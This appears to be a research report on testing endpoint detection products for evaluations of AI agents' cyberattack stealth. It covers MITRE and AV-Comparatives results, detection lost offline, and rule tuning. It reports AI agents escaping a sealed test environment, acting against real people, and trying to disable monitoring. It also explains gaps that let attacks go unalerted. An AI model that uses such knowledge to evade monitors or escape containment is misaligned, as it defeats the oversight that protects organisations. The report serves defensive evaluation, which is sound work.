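A product could do well in a test like this by raising alerts about nearly everything. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that some ATT&CK techniques, such as opening a Unix command shell, can be ordinary activity. ESET, a participating vendor, reports that MITRE later stopped counting telemetry as a detection and added harmless steps to catch false alarms. The 2024 round had 20 harmless checks in its detection phase and 30 in its protection phase, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. The manager of the evaluations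 told CyberScoop, in an interview that MITRE republished, that some vendors had a higher rate of false alarms than of detections.

MITRE doesn't rank the products or name a winner, which leaves vendors free to pick the numbers that flatter them.

### The 2025 round and the vendors that stayed out

MITRE (2025) published its most recent results on 10 December 2025. The tests used two attacks, one imitating Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff and exploiting cloud accounts, and the other imitating Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. They were MITRE's first tests to include an attack on cloud infrastructure.

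Eleven vendors took part, including CrowdStrike, Sophos and Trend Micro. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that 30 took part in 2023 and 19 in 2024.

Microsoft withdrew from MITRE's evaluations in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave much the same reason. SentinelOne (2025), for example, wanted its engineers to work on customer projects and its product roadmap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that participation takes a lot of vendors' staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's aims. A product manager at another security company suggested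 that vendors disliked having their alerts counted, which MITRE began doing in 2024.

Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater". CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 round but took part in this one.

Three of the six market leaders that Prinos and Brush listed were therefore missing. MITRE's latest results for Defender are from the 2024 round, and Microsoft has had time to change the product since.

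In *Game of clones*, Thompson and McIntyre (2025) of Sophos compared the 2025 attacks with real ones and found most of the details convincing, but noticed some shortcuts. In part of the Mustang Panda attack, the intruder moved straight from the first computer to the domain controller with the same account, without having to steal the password of a more privileged one, and ran only three commands to explore the network. An AI agent that starts with no knowledge of a network would probably have to explore much more, and in the Alias Robotics studies, scanning or password guessing usually gave the attacker away.

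Much of the Mustang Panda attack also closely resembled one that Trend Micro, one of the eleven participants, had described in a public report. This may have given Trend Micro's product an advantage, though not an improper one, since the company's customers benefit from its research too.

MITRE planned seven protection tests but dropped one, in which the intruder tampered with the trust between login systems. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the malicious actions were too difficult to tell from legitimate administration.

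Another of the seven consisted entirely of harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason nevertheless advertises "zero false positives" for the round. That claim may cover only the detection tests, but the company doesn't make that clear in its summary of the scores.

MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 evaluations. At least one company, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part. The enterprise results don't appear to have come out by early December, though MITRE published those of the previous two rounds on 11 and 10 December.

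### Patterns in 16,400 detection results

Shen and colleagues analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors across the four rounds that MITRE ran between 2018 and 2022. They found that most products had become much better at recording attacks. In the 2022 round, three-quarters of the products recorded more than 80% of the steps.

In MITRE's 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across 20 steps. MITRE had divided those steps into 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's Falcon recorded 152 of them, or 87%, and raised an alert for 64, or 37%. All three percentages describe the same product and attack, so a tester who reports that a product "detected 87% of the agent's actions" has to say how large an action is and whether a log entry without an alert counts.

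The researchers also warn about laboratory tests in which the defenders know the attack beforehand and adjust their products to suit it. MITRE's marks for delays and configuration changes give a partial check on this. Shen and colleagues calculated the share of recorded steps that had neither mark. In the 2020 round, it was close to 100% for SentinelOne and about 60% for OpenText and Deep Instinct. But a vendor that had prepared its product for the announced hacking group before the test began would have received no mark for doing so. An AI test would also miss such preparation if testers recorded only the rule tuning that happens after the first run.

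Results for the same ATT&CK technique varied widely between rounds. Every product in the 2020 round recorded the attacker packing stolen data into an archive, but only one of 30 did in 2022. Attackers can carry out the same technique in quite different ways, so testers can't assume that a product's past score for a technique applies to whatever an AI agent does under the same label.

Endpoint products also seem to need context from the earlier steps of an attack. Four of the protection tests in 2022 covered parts of what had been one continuous attack in the detection test. In three of these, 55% to 73% of products blocked the attack, compared with 95% in each of the first two protection tests. Shen and colleagues think the products had seen too few earlier steps to recognize the attacks, but they also note that some of these attacks used stealthier methods. If they are right about context,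 testers who split a long attack into short exercises may make an AI agent look stealthier than it would be over a whole intrusion.

MITRE's data didn't show how many false alarms each product raised or how long the delays were. MITRE also published no raw logs, so nobody can test a new detection rule on the old attacks.

### An attack that vendors don't know in advance

AV-Comparatives, an independent test laboratory, began testing EDR detection in 2025. It works with each vendor to set up the product but doesn't tell the vendor which techniques it will use or in what order, and it writes a new attack for each round.

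The laboratory runs all products in detect-only mode because it can't make one malicious file that is sure to get past every product. With blocking off, each attack starts from the same point and continues to the end. The laboratory acknowledges that most companies leave blocking switched on.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 12 | 14 |
| Steps a product must detect | Two-thirds, by alert or telemetry | Two-thirds, by alert or telemetry, with events linked across stages |
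| False alarms allowed | Two alerts across five noise tests | Alerts in three of five noise tests |

The noise tests imitate routine administration, such as running a network diagnostic script. AV-Comparatives keeps them separate from the attack so that a false alarm can't be mistaken for a detection. It publishes details of a noise test only when a product fails it.

In AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2025* (2025), the vendor may help testers search when they find neither an alert nor any telemetry for a step. The report describes several such sessions with CrowdStrike, including one that turned up detailed Falcon records of a malicious file arriving and unpacking. Searching with the vendor is a fair way to find out whether the evidence exists, but it is likely to overestimate an ordinary company's chance of finding it. Testers of AI agents should therefore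 report what they found alone separately from what the vendor helped them find.

CrowdStrike had also chosen the most aggressive detection settings, and with them Falcon raised alerts at ten of the 12 steps. One of these steps was the theft of documents from the domain controller. AV-Comparatives counted it as detected because Falcon had flagged the PowerShell program that the attacker was using, but no alert or log entry showed that any documents had left. A company would still have had good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't have known from Falcon what it had lost.

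Bitdefender's 2026 results illustrate the difference between an alert and a record. In AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the product recorded all 14 steps and raised alerts at 11. One of the three steps without an alert was the last, a DCSync attack, in which the intruder poses as a domain controller and requests password hashes from a real one. An AI agent with enough privileges could use DCSync to get the hash that AISI set as the goal in Zero Energy. Bitdefender's earlier alerts might well have led a security team to the intruder before then.

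### Publishing only the products that pass

AV-Comparatives publishes results only for products that it certifies, so the published results are better on average than the full set. Vendors whose products fail receive private feedback, which probably makes vendors more willing to enter.

Suppose 15 products enter a test. Nine pass, detecting 85% of the steps on average, and six fail, detecting 50% on average. The average for all 15 is 71%, but readers see only the 85%.

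Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many products failed. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) lists nine certified products but doesn't give the number of entrants. Its *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) gives the number tested as seven, which must be wrong if nine passed. The seven may be left over from the previous year, since *EDR Detection Validation 2025* (2025) gives the same number. CrowdStrike passed in 2025 but isn't on the 2026 list, and outsiders can't tell whether it failed or didn't enter.

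Evaluators of AI agents who pick a product from the certified list will probably get one that is better than average, with settings its maker helped choose. The agent will then look less dangerous than it is, as it does when vendors of weaker products opt out of testing. If a contract forbids testers from naming a product that did badly, they can at least publish how many products they tried.

The same bias could affect results for AI agents. A laboratory that drops runs in which the agent got stuck early, or publishes only its most striking demonstration, will mislead readers about how often agents are caught.

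### A list of what each product records

In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) tested eleven endpoint products against four ways of delivering an attack. They cautioned that customised rules can change a product's performance significantly, and that much then depends on the experience of the people running it. A laboratory that installs an unfamiliar EDR product for a single AI test will probably run it less well than a company that has used it for years.

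The EDR Telemetry Project scores products on which kinds of event they collect and runs no attacks against them. In a sharply critical 2026 post, *EDR Telemetry Project*, Magonia reports that people in online forums often cite the scores as evidence that one product is better than another. Magonia objects that a product can receive full marks for an event that customers can't search or use in a detection rule. It quotes a statement on the project's GitHub pages that the scores don't measure detection or prevention, and complains that the project's main website omits this warning and invites visitors to use the data for buying decisions.

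The post gives one side of a personal dispute, since the project's creator had earlier accused the post's author of spreading misinformation, but its technical objection is sound. Testers can use the project's tables to rule out products that lack an event they need. Before relying on a product listed as having that event, they should trigger the event themselves and check that they can find and export the record.

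### Scoring an attacker that has no script

MITRE and AV-Comparatives can calculate percentages because they write the list of steps before the attack. AISI had no such list for Zero Energy, which had no planted attack path. Testers can instead compile a list after each run from the agent's commands and their output, as Dreadnode's Ares does, but then its length depends on the agent.

Measuring detection as the share of an agent's actions that trigger alerts can make a noisy agent look stealthy. Suppose one agent takes 40 actions and the product raises alerts for 10 of them, while another takes 400 and triggers alerts for 20. The first agent has a detection rate of 25% and the second only 5%, even though the second gave the security team twice as many alerts.

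Testers would do better to count milestones, such as each password, machine or level of privilege the agent gained, and to record whether an alert came before each one. Two agents can then be compared even if one of them scans the same server 300 times. Testers should also report the total number of alerts, because an agent may trigger most of them between milestones.

MITRE's categories work just as well without a script, since testers can apply them to any action once they know what the agent did. The same is true of the method Shen and colleagues used to test whether a product could follow an attack from one step to the next. They drew a graph that linked two steps if the first started the program that carried out the second, or wrote a file that the second read. They then removed every step that a product had missed and checked whether the remaining steps were still connected, which they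 were for 25 of the 30 products in the 2022 round. Testers could draw the same graph from an agent's actual commands, though this would take a lot of work for a fifteen-hour run.

Retests are harder to copy in tests of AI agents. If a vendor changes a setting during a scripted test, the tester can repeat the same step and see whether an alert appears, but an AI agent may do something else the second time. From 2027, AV-Comparatives will apply a stricter rule, under which settings are final once the test starts and a product that doesn't work as expected will generally get no second attempt. Testers of AI agents could also make settings final at the start. But if a product in detect-only mode blocks the agent by mistake, they should report that run separately.

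Ranges for testing AI agents should also include harmless activity during the attack. Separate noise tests before the first run are useful for checking that the product isn't raising alerts about everything. During the run, though, an AI agent could imitate the administrators or wait until they are busy, but only if there is administrator activity on the network. MITRE's 2025 round was more realistic in this respect because administrators ran several of the same commands as the Scattered Spider intruder. Thompson and McIntyre judged the intruder's commands suspicious partly because they came from someone who had logged in from an outside address.

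PIVOT, a new test from the London company SE Labs, may offer a closer model for scoring. In July 2026, SE Labs began attacking endpoint products with human hackers who imitate known groups. CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks are among the vendors that have joined. Poireault reports that the test follows each attack to its end and separates products that stopped it before serious harm from those that detected it but did not stop the intruder. Testers could sort AI attack runs in the same way, whatever path the agent took. SE Labs expects to publish its first results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

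## What detection is lost when the test network is cut off from the internet

AISI kept internet access off throughout its Zero Energy tests, so the endpoint protection presumably had to work without its vendor's servers. In most companies, those servers do part of the detecting, called cloud-delivered detection. Without this connection, a product may miss an attack it would catch in an ordinary office. But any connection testers open for the product could also let the AI agent out of the test network.

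### What still works offline

Microsoft Defender's antivirus component runs some of its detection engines on the computer and others in the cloud. On the computer, small machine-learning models classify files within milliseconds, while other engines scan memory, scripts and command lines. If the local engines can't identify a file, Defender sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers, where larger models analyze it. Other vendors divide the work in roughly the same way.

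| Function | On the machine | On the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| File reputation | Saved signatures and small models | Checks against what the vendor knows about the file and where it came from |
| Sample analysis | A brief simulated run of the file | A full run on an isolated machine, and larger models that read the whole file |
| Behavioural models | Fixed rules about suspicious sequences of actions | Models that judge the whole chain of programs |
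| Intelligence from other customers | Whatever came with the last update | New protection within minutes |
| Managed hunting | None | Analysts who search customers' records for intruders |
| Console | None, if the vendor hosts it | Alerts, searches and remote commands |

The behavioural models matter most for the stolen-password attack on a file server, because the intruder may not need a malicious file. Microsoft lists lateral movement among the techniques its cloud models are meant to detect. Without these models, Defender has only the fixed rules on the server.

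Some features that sound local also depend on the cloud. According to Microsoft, these include tamper protection, which stops an intruder from changing Defender's settings. An agent that tries to switch off live monitoring, as the one in *Autonomous Adversary* did, might therefore succeed more easily in a sealed range than in a real company. Some attack surface reduction rules also need the cloud, such as one that blocks programs that are too new or too rare, but the credential-theft and remote-execution rules still fired in Prinos and Brush's lab with cloud protection off.

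A fully sealed network loses the Defender portal. It also loses automatic containment, because the decision to contain an account is made in Microsoft's cloud. Miller (2023), in *Cloud is at the Core of Microsoft Defender Services*, concludes that Defender services aren't useful to customers who can't connect. This is about right for the EDR functions but overstated for the antivirus engines, which keep running.

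CrowdStrike's *Offline Protection for Remote Systems* makes the stronger claim that the company's Falcon sensor carries all the prevention technology it needs to protect a computer offline. It adds that the sensor stores event details until the connection returns. In CrowdStrike's demonstration *How machine learning on the Falcon sensor provides better protection*, the presenter disconnects a computer, alters a known malware file so that its digital fingerprint no longer matches, and runs it twice. Falcon blocks it both times, but the alert reaches the console only after the presenter reconnects the computer.

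That is one file, chosen by the vendor, but it suggests that Falcon could repeatedly block an agent in a sealed range without any alerts appearing in the console. In a stealth test, testers who counted only console alerts would then wrongly conclude that the agent had gone unnoticed.

Vendors are moving some of their newer AI onto the computers they protect. *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that Falcon's sensor now includes a small language model, while the large models stay in the cloud. The small model works offline, but it runs on a neural processing unit, a chip for AI calculations. Virtual machines in a range will rarely have one, so testers may not get this protection.

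A sensor may also do nothing if testers install it offline. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud* explains that this product's sensor then starts in bypass mode and blocks nothing until it first contacts the console to collect its policy. Testers who build the whole range offline could therefore run every attack against an inactive product. Before they cut the connection, they should let each sensor contact the console and check that it has received its policy.

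### Malicious files with and without a connection

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures for how much detection is lost offline. In March 2026, the laboratory scanned 10,000 malicious files with 20 consumer products, both with and without an internet connection.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% |
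| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| Sophos | 85.5% | 96.8% |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% |

Microsoft's product missed about 190 files online and 1,080 offline, nearly six times as many. Five products, including Bitdefender's, scored the same online and offline. A product's online score is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in a range without internet access.

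The gap is probably wider for brand-new files. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the start of February and let the products update before testing them in March, so vendors had about a month to add signatures for even the newest ones. But the offline figures cover only scanning. AV-Comparatives ran the remaining files with a connection, so the test didn't measure how many the products would have stopped offline once the files were running.

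A detection product in a sealed range may raise more false alarms as well as too few alerts about the attacker. The false alarms can increase because the product can't check a suspicious file against the vendor's list of safe ones.

File detection rates are a weak guide to how well a tool detects hands-on intrusion, because an intruder with a stolen password may not use any malicious files. Scanning 10,000 files also would not trigger Defender's automatic containment, which Prinos and Brush found responded to lateral movement, data collection and DCSync attacks. For an AI attacker, losing containment could matter far more than the nine-percentage-point drop in the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner.

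### The US Navy's test without the cloud

The US Navy ran a prize challenge, AI ATAC 1, in which endpoint products had to work without a cloud connection. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out. Four vendors entered products that use machine learning. For comparison, the laboratory added a network detector, a separate algorithm for judging files, and two signature-based endpoint products. The challenge rules keep all the names secret. Vendors had to train their products beforehand, and after the submission date the products could not receive updates or send anything out.

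The laboratory delivered each of 100,000 files, half of them malicious, to a fresh virtual machine running one product. The product had about 90 seconds to examine the file before the control program opened it, and about 90 more to react. With about 2,000 machines running at once, testing each product took around 15 hours. About 1,000 of the malicious files were new programs that no vendor had seen.

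| Tool | All malicious files detected | Known malicious programs | New malicious programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four endpoint products with machine learning | 45–51% | 60–88% | 28–46% |
| Two signature-based endpoint products | 49–65% | 68–77% | About 4% |
| Network detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| File-judging algorithm | 60% | 94% | 60% |

False alarms were rare. At least 98.9% of the files that each tool flagged were malicious.

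The choice of files explains much of why the overall detection rates were low. Nearly half of the malicious files were web pages, PDFs and other files that weren't Windows programs, and several products hardly examined those. The laboratory never tested the same products with a cloud connection, so the study can't show how much detection they lost without it. Some malware may also have done nothing without internet access, which would have given the products less to detect.

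The products are also old, since the winner was announced in spring 2020. In *Endpoint protection vendors*, a mailing-list post from that November, Bridges (2020) noted the ban on cloud connections and thought CrowdStrike's product needed a cloud connection. If vendors like CrowdStrike stayed out for that reason, the results cover products that were better suited than most to working offline.

The 4% figure is the most useful one for tests of AI agents. On Zero Energy, the OpenAI models built or repaired their own tools, for which no vendor would have had a signature. A sealed range with signature-based antivirus could miss nearly every program that such an agent writes. The endpoint products with machine learning detected about ten times as many new programs, but each still missed more than half.

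### The risk of leaving a connection open

The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had first escaped a test environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and promises more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

AISI's agents had internet access in their July tests and acted against real people without first having to escape. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will leave a connection alone just because it belongs to the security product. They have to design that connection to withstand an attacker as capable as the model they are testing.

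### Four ways to connect the product

| Design | What it restores | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of vendor addresses | Nearly all cloud functions | A direct route out from every machine, including those the agent controls |
| Relay on a separate management network | The same functions | The relay itself, and a second network that links the machines |
| On-premises console | Alerts, searches and central control | The console server, but no route to the internet |
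| Uploading the records after the run | Some cloud alerts, too late to block anything | A connection from machines that may still hold the agent's programs |

With an **allow-list**, the firewall blocks all traffic except to the addresses the product needs. This is the simplest design and the closest to how a company would run the product. Vendors often use large hosting services, and an entry that covers a whole service would also let the agent reach other customers' servers. Testers should therefore list exact names where they can, and leave out the web address of the administrators' console, which the sensors don't need.

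If the product uploads a program that the agent wrote, the vendor may analyze it by running it on its own servers, outside the range. The testers should ask the vendor whether a program running there can reach the internet. They could turn off uploads instead, but Microsoft warns that Defender's "block at first sight" feature, which stops new malware within seconds, won't work without them.

Oak Ridge's range offers a partial model of a relay. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes a single computer that served as a firewall, switched internet access on and off, and recorded the connections that products under test tried to make. The laboratory turned the internet on while it built the range and off for AI ATAC 1. In a later challenge, it gave test machines extra network cards so that measurements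 and control commands travelled separately from the attack traffic.

Testers could adapt this design so that sensors send their traffic over the separate network to a relay, which forwards it only to the vendor. The testers could then log all the connections and cut them off in one place. They probably couldn't read the traffic, because endpoint sensors commonly reject connections that are decrypted in transit.

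Oak Ridge used its switch to keep products offline, so its experience doesn't show that a relay would contain an AI agent. An agent with administrator rights on the file server can use both of the server's network cards, so the management network should prevent the machines from contacting each other. The relay should accept only sensor traffic, store no passwords that work elsewhere, and run on separate hardware, so that an agent that breaks out of a virtual machine isn't on the same host as the relay.

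**On-premises console.** A few vendors sell versions that customers can run entirely on their own servers. SentinelOne (2026) announced an expanded product line in March for networks with no internet connection, which it says has "zero cloud dependency" and processes all data in the customer's own environment. This is the safest way to keep a commercial console in a range, but it can't supply live intelligence from other customers, and the vendor's analysts can't watch for intruders remotely. The console also becomes a target, as Velociraptor did in the Alias Robotics studies.

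The results may apply to fewer companies, since most use the cloud version. It is also unclear how much a local server can make up for the missing cloud. One AI ATAC 1 entry with its own on-site server caught 35 new malicious programs that every other tool missed, but it detected only 38% of the new programs overall, and two other endpoint entries detected more.

**Uploading records afterwards.** Falcon stores events while offline, so testers could run the attack in a sealed range and reconnect the sensors afterwards for the vendor's cloud to analyze the records. But the cloud couldn't block programs or contain accounts during the attack, and it may analyze a day's records differently when they arrive together than when they arrive live.

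CrowdStrike wrote its offline guidance for remote workers' laptops, so testers should do a trial run to check that the sensor can store fifteen hours of events from a busy attack. An AI agent with enough control of a machine might also delete the stored events. Before reconnecting, testers need to shut down the AI agent and stop any programs it left behind, then allow connections only to the vendor's addresses. Restoring the machines to a clean snapshot first would be safer, but it would erase the events that still need to be uploaded.

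Testers can measure what an internet connection adds to detection without giving an AI agent access to it. They could run a scripted attack several times with the product connected and several times with it disconnected, then compare the alerts and blocks at each step. The script's steps are fixed, so it can't search for a way out of the range. If the product contains a stolen account only when connected, the testers will know that a sealed range makes an AI agent's job easier at that step. They could then run the agent offline and report the scripted comparison next to the agent's score. The agent may choose steps that the script never tried, so the comparison would be only a rough guide to the detection the agent avoided because the product was offline.

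## How the choice and tuning of rules changes a stealth result

An AI agent can run a command on a file server and raise no alert, even though working sensors record it, because nobody enabled the rule that matches the command. Elastic supplies more than 1,000 ready-made detection rules for its SIEM, and most stay off until the customer enables them. A tester who reports that an agent went undetected therefore has to say which rules were running.

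### One rule in detail

An intruder with an administrator's password can run commands on another computer through WMI, Windows' remote management feature. Elastic's *Suspicious Cmd Execution via WMI* is one detection rule for this technique.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent program | WmiPrvSE.exe, through which WMI starts other programs |
| Program | cmd.exe, the command prompt |
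| Command-line options | Run quietly, close afterwards, and save the output and error messages together |
| Where the output goes | Usually a temporary folder or a hidden administrators' share on the same machine |
| Severity | High, with a risk score of 73 out of 100 |
| ATT&CK labels | Include WMI, the Windows command shell and remote services |
| Schedule | Every five minutes, over the past nine minutes of records |
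| Limit | 100 alerts each time it runs |

An event has to meet all the conditions in the first four rows to trigger the rule. Impacket, a free toolkit popular with penetration testers and criminals, leaves this pattern when it runs a command through WMI and collects the output. An agent that uses Impacket unchanged will probably trigger the rule, but one that starts its program directly, without the command prompt, won't.

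A broader rule, Elastic's *WMI Incoming Lateral Movement* (2020), would probably catch both agents. It matches most programs that WMI starts within 20 seconds of a connection from another machine. Administrators also use WMI this way, so Elastic warns that the rule may be noisy and rates it medium, with a risk score of 47. The query already excludes a few common tools, including Microsoft's software deployment system.

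Customers add their own exceptions. Security Onion's *Sigma* gives the example of a nightly vulnerability scan that keeps triggering an alert. The customer can stop these alerts by excluding the scanner's address from that one rule. For the narrower WMI rule, Elastic recommends tying each exception to a particular account, machine, parent program and command pattern. An exception for cmd.exe alone would effectively disable the rule.

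The severity grade often decides whether a rule runs. Elastic advises new customers to start with critical and high rules for the data they collect, which usually leaves 30 to 80 of the 1,000. ASGARD's *Sigma*, the manual for another detection product, similarly recommends enabling critical rules first, then high ones, testing medium rules one at a time, and leaving low ones off. But grades are judgments that can change. An older version of the narrower WMI rule had a medium grade and a score of 47. A tester who enabled only high and critical rules would have missed the Impacket command with the old version and caught it with the new one, even though the agent did the same thing.

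### What coverage figures measure

Vendors often advertise the share of ATT&CK techniques that their rules cover. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined three commercial rule sets as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

| Rule set | Rules | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
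| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Counting only rules with a high risk score, which analysts are most likely to act on, roughly halved coverage for Splunk and Elastic. Sigma, a public collection of rules in a format many SIEMs can use, covered 79%, but its many contributors may not all check their rules to the same standard.

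None of the three commercial sets had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these had no effective detection method, often because any rule would raise too many false alarms. Others happen outside the systems an endpoint product monitors, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. A vendor would therefore have to write some bad rules to cover the whole catalogue.

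A technique counts as covered if it has at least one rule. Elastic's narrower WMI rule would be enough for WMI to count as covered, even though an intruder can use WMI in many ways that the rule doesn't match. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, the use of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code, while roughly a tenth of the techniques had just one rule. Two products with the same coverage figure can therefore catch quite different attacks.

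Vendors also label the same threats inconsistently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 named threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, that at least two of the rule sets mentioned. For 19 of them, no two vendors shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk had written almost the same rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled it as an attacker controlling a machine and Splunk as an attacker stealing data. If testers match alerts to an agent's actions by ATT&CK label, they might credit only one of the two products for the same alert. They can avoid this by matching on machine, process and time instead.

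The newer figures come from vendors. CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules, studied hundreds of working SIEMs in 2025. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that these SIEMs had rules for an average of 21% of ATT&CK techniques. According to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025), the same SIEMs collected enough telemetry to detect more than 90% of the techniques. An average of 13% of their rules could never fire because of problems such as missing log fields.

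Picus, which sells simulated attacks, reported in 2026 that its customers' systems scored 58% for logging the attacks but only 14% for raising alerts (eSecurity Planet, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*). Picus and CardinalOps both benefit when customers worry about such gaps. CardinalOps's 21% came from counting techniques that had a rule, while Picus ran attacks, so the closeness of the two figures means little. Still, both results suggest that a range with every available rule switched on would be much better at raising alerts than a typical company's systems.

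### One attack run with three scores

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI agent completes an attack in 20 steps over one day. Testers then score the stored records separately with the vendor's default rules, with every available rule, and with a set that an experienced team has tuned to produce few false alarms. Each detected step raises one alert. The stealth score is the share of steps that raise none.

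| | Steps | Vendor defaults | All rules | Low-noise set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network | 6 | 1 detected | 5 detected | 0 detected |
| Stealing passwords | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Logging on with stolen passwords | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Running commands on other machines | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Copying files out | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total detected | 20 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| **Stealth score** | | **70%** | **20%** | **85%** |
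| First alert | | Step 4 | Step 1 | Step 8 |
| Alerts from harmless activity that day | | 40 | 3,000 | 2 |

A news story could accurately report that the agent evaded detection for 20% of its steps, with every rule switched on, or for 85%, with the low-noise set. The low-noise set might have protected the company best despite the more alarming figure, because analysts would have had only five alerts to read that day, three of them from the agent. With every rule switched on, only 16 of 3,016 alerts came from the agent, and the analysts might not have reached any of them in time. The low-noise set would still have given the agent seven steps before the first alert, which could be too many if one of those steps did serious damage.

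*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites studies of real security teams that disagree about whether the worse problem is a lack of coverage or rules so unspecific that analysts waste time on harmless alerts. A stealth score counts only missed attack steps, so testers need to report the number of harmless alerts beside it.

### How many alerts a real team receives

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NCSA's monitoring raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020. The average fell to 24,965 from December 2020 to July 2022, with better rules.

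By then the centre was also blocking some attackers automatically, which dealt with 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day. If each alert took three minutes to check, one day's alerts would take about 690 hours, which is the work of 86 people on eight-hour shifts, and the team had nine members.

In the later period, 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, or about one in 13,000, came from attacks that succeeded. This ratio overstates how easy the attacks were to find, because a single attack produced 1,101 of those alerts. The intruder had entered through a database account with no password, then used the machine to scan 250 outside computers within five seconds. The other two successful attacks raised 13 alerts between them, or about one in 1.1 million.

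The break-in through the database account raised no alert. The scan raised one at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off at 7:11. An AI agent could do a lot in those three and a half hours. If a tester reported only that the attack triggered 1,101 alerts, readers would probably assume a much faster response.

If the agent's 16 alerts from the hypothetical run were among the 13,800 that this team had left after automatic blocking, an analyst who checked 500 at random would have about a 45% chance of opening at least one of the agent's. Real analysts usually start with the most severe alerts, so their chances would depend on the severity the rules assigned to the agent's actions.

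Noise can also stop an alert from appearing. Security Onion processes at most 5,000 results each time a Sigma rule runs. If a harmless program produces more matches than that, the intruder's match may be among those the system drops.

The NCSA figures cover network alerts from one research centre that lets outside scientists connect to parts of its network. A company with a closed network might receive far fewer alerts, and endpoint products may have quite different rates of false alarms.

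### Why an empty range flatters the rules

In NCSA's later period, 49% of alerts were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was acceptable. Scheduled vulnerability scans, hired penetration testers and old systems with weak encryption all caused such alerts. Another 27% came from real attackers who failed to get in.

A range with no staff, no maintenance and no failed attacks from outside has almost none of this activity. A rule that raised an alert whenever WMI started a program would look excellent there, because only the agent would trigger it. In the hypothetical example, harmless alerts would fall to nearly zero for all three rule sets. The set with every rule enabled would then seem the obvious choice, although a real company would probably have turned many of those rules off within a week.

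Testers therefore need to simulate harmless activity that resembles an attack. Scripts that browse the web and edit documents help, but they don't test the WMI rules. According to Elastic's notes, the narrower rule is likely to raise false alarms on remote management, software distribution, backup and helpdesk tools. Testers can read the corresponding notes for each rule they plan to use and run the listed tools in the range. They should vary the timing and the accounts, since it is easy to write an exception for activity that one administrator repeats at the same time every day.

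The range should run like this for a while before the attack, so that testers can add the exceptions a company would. Elastic suggests running the first rules for at least two weeks before enabling more. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run Defender's policies in audit mode for 30 days, watching for false alarms, before blocking anything. A shorter period may be enough for a range, as long as it includes occasional jobs such as monthly software updates.

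AI coding agents have become another source of harmless alerts because they may open command shells, read stored passwords, download packages and create network tunnels, much as an intruder would. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's review of 16.9 million alerts from its customers. AI tools and agents accounted for about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, but the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The vendor classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

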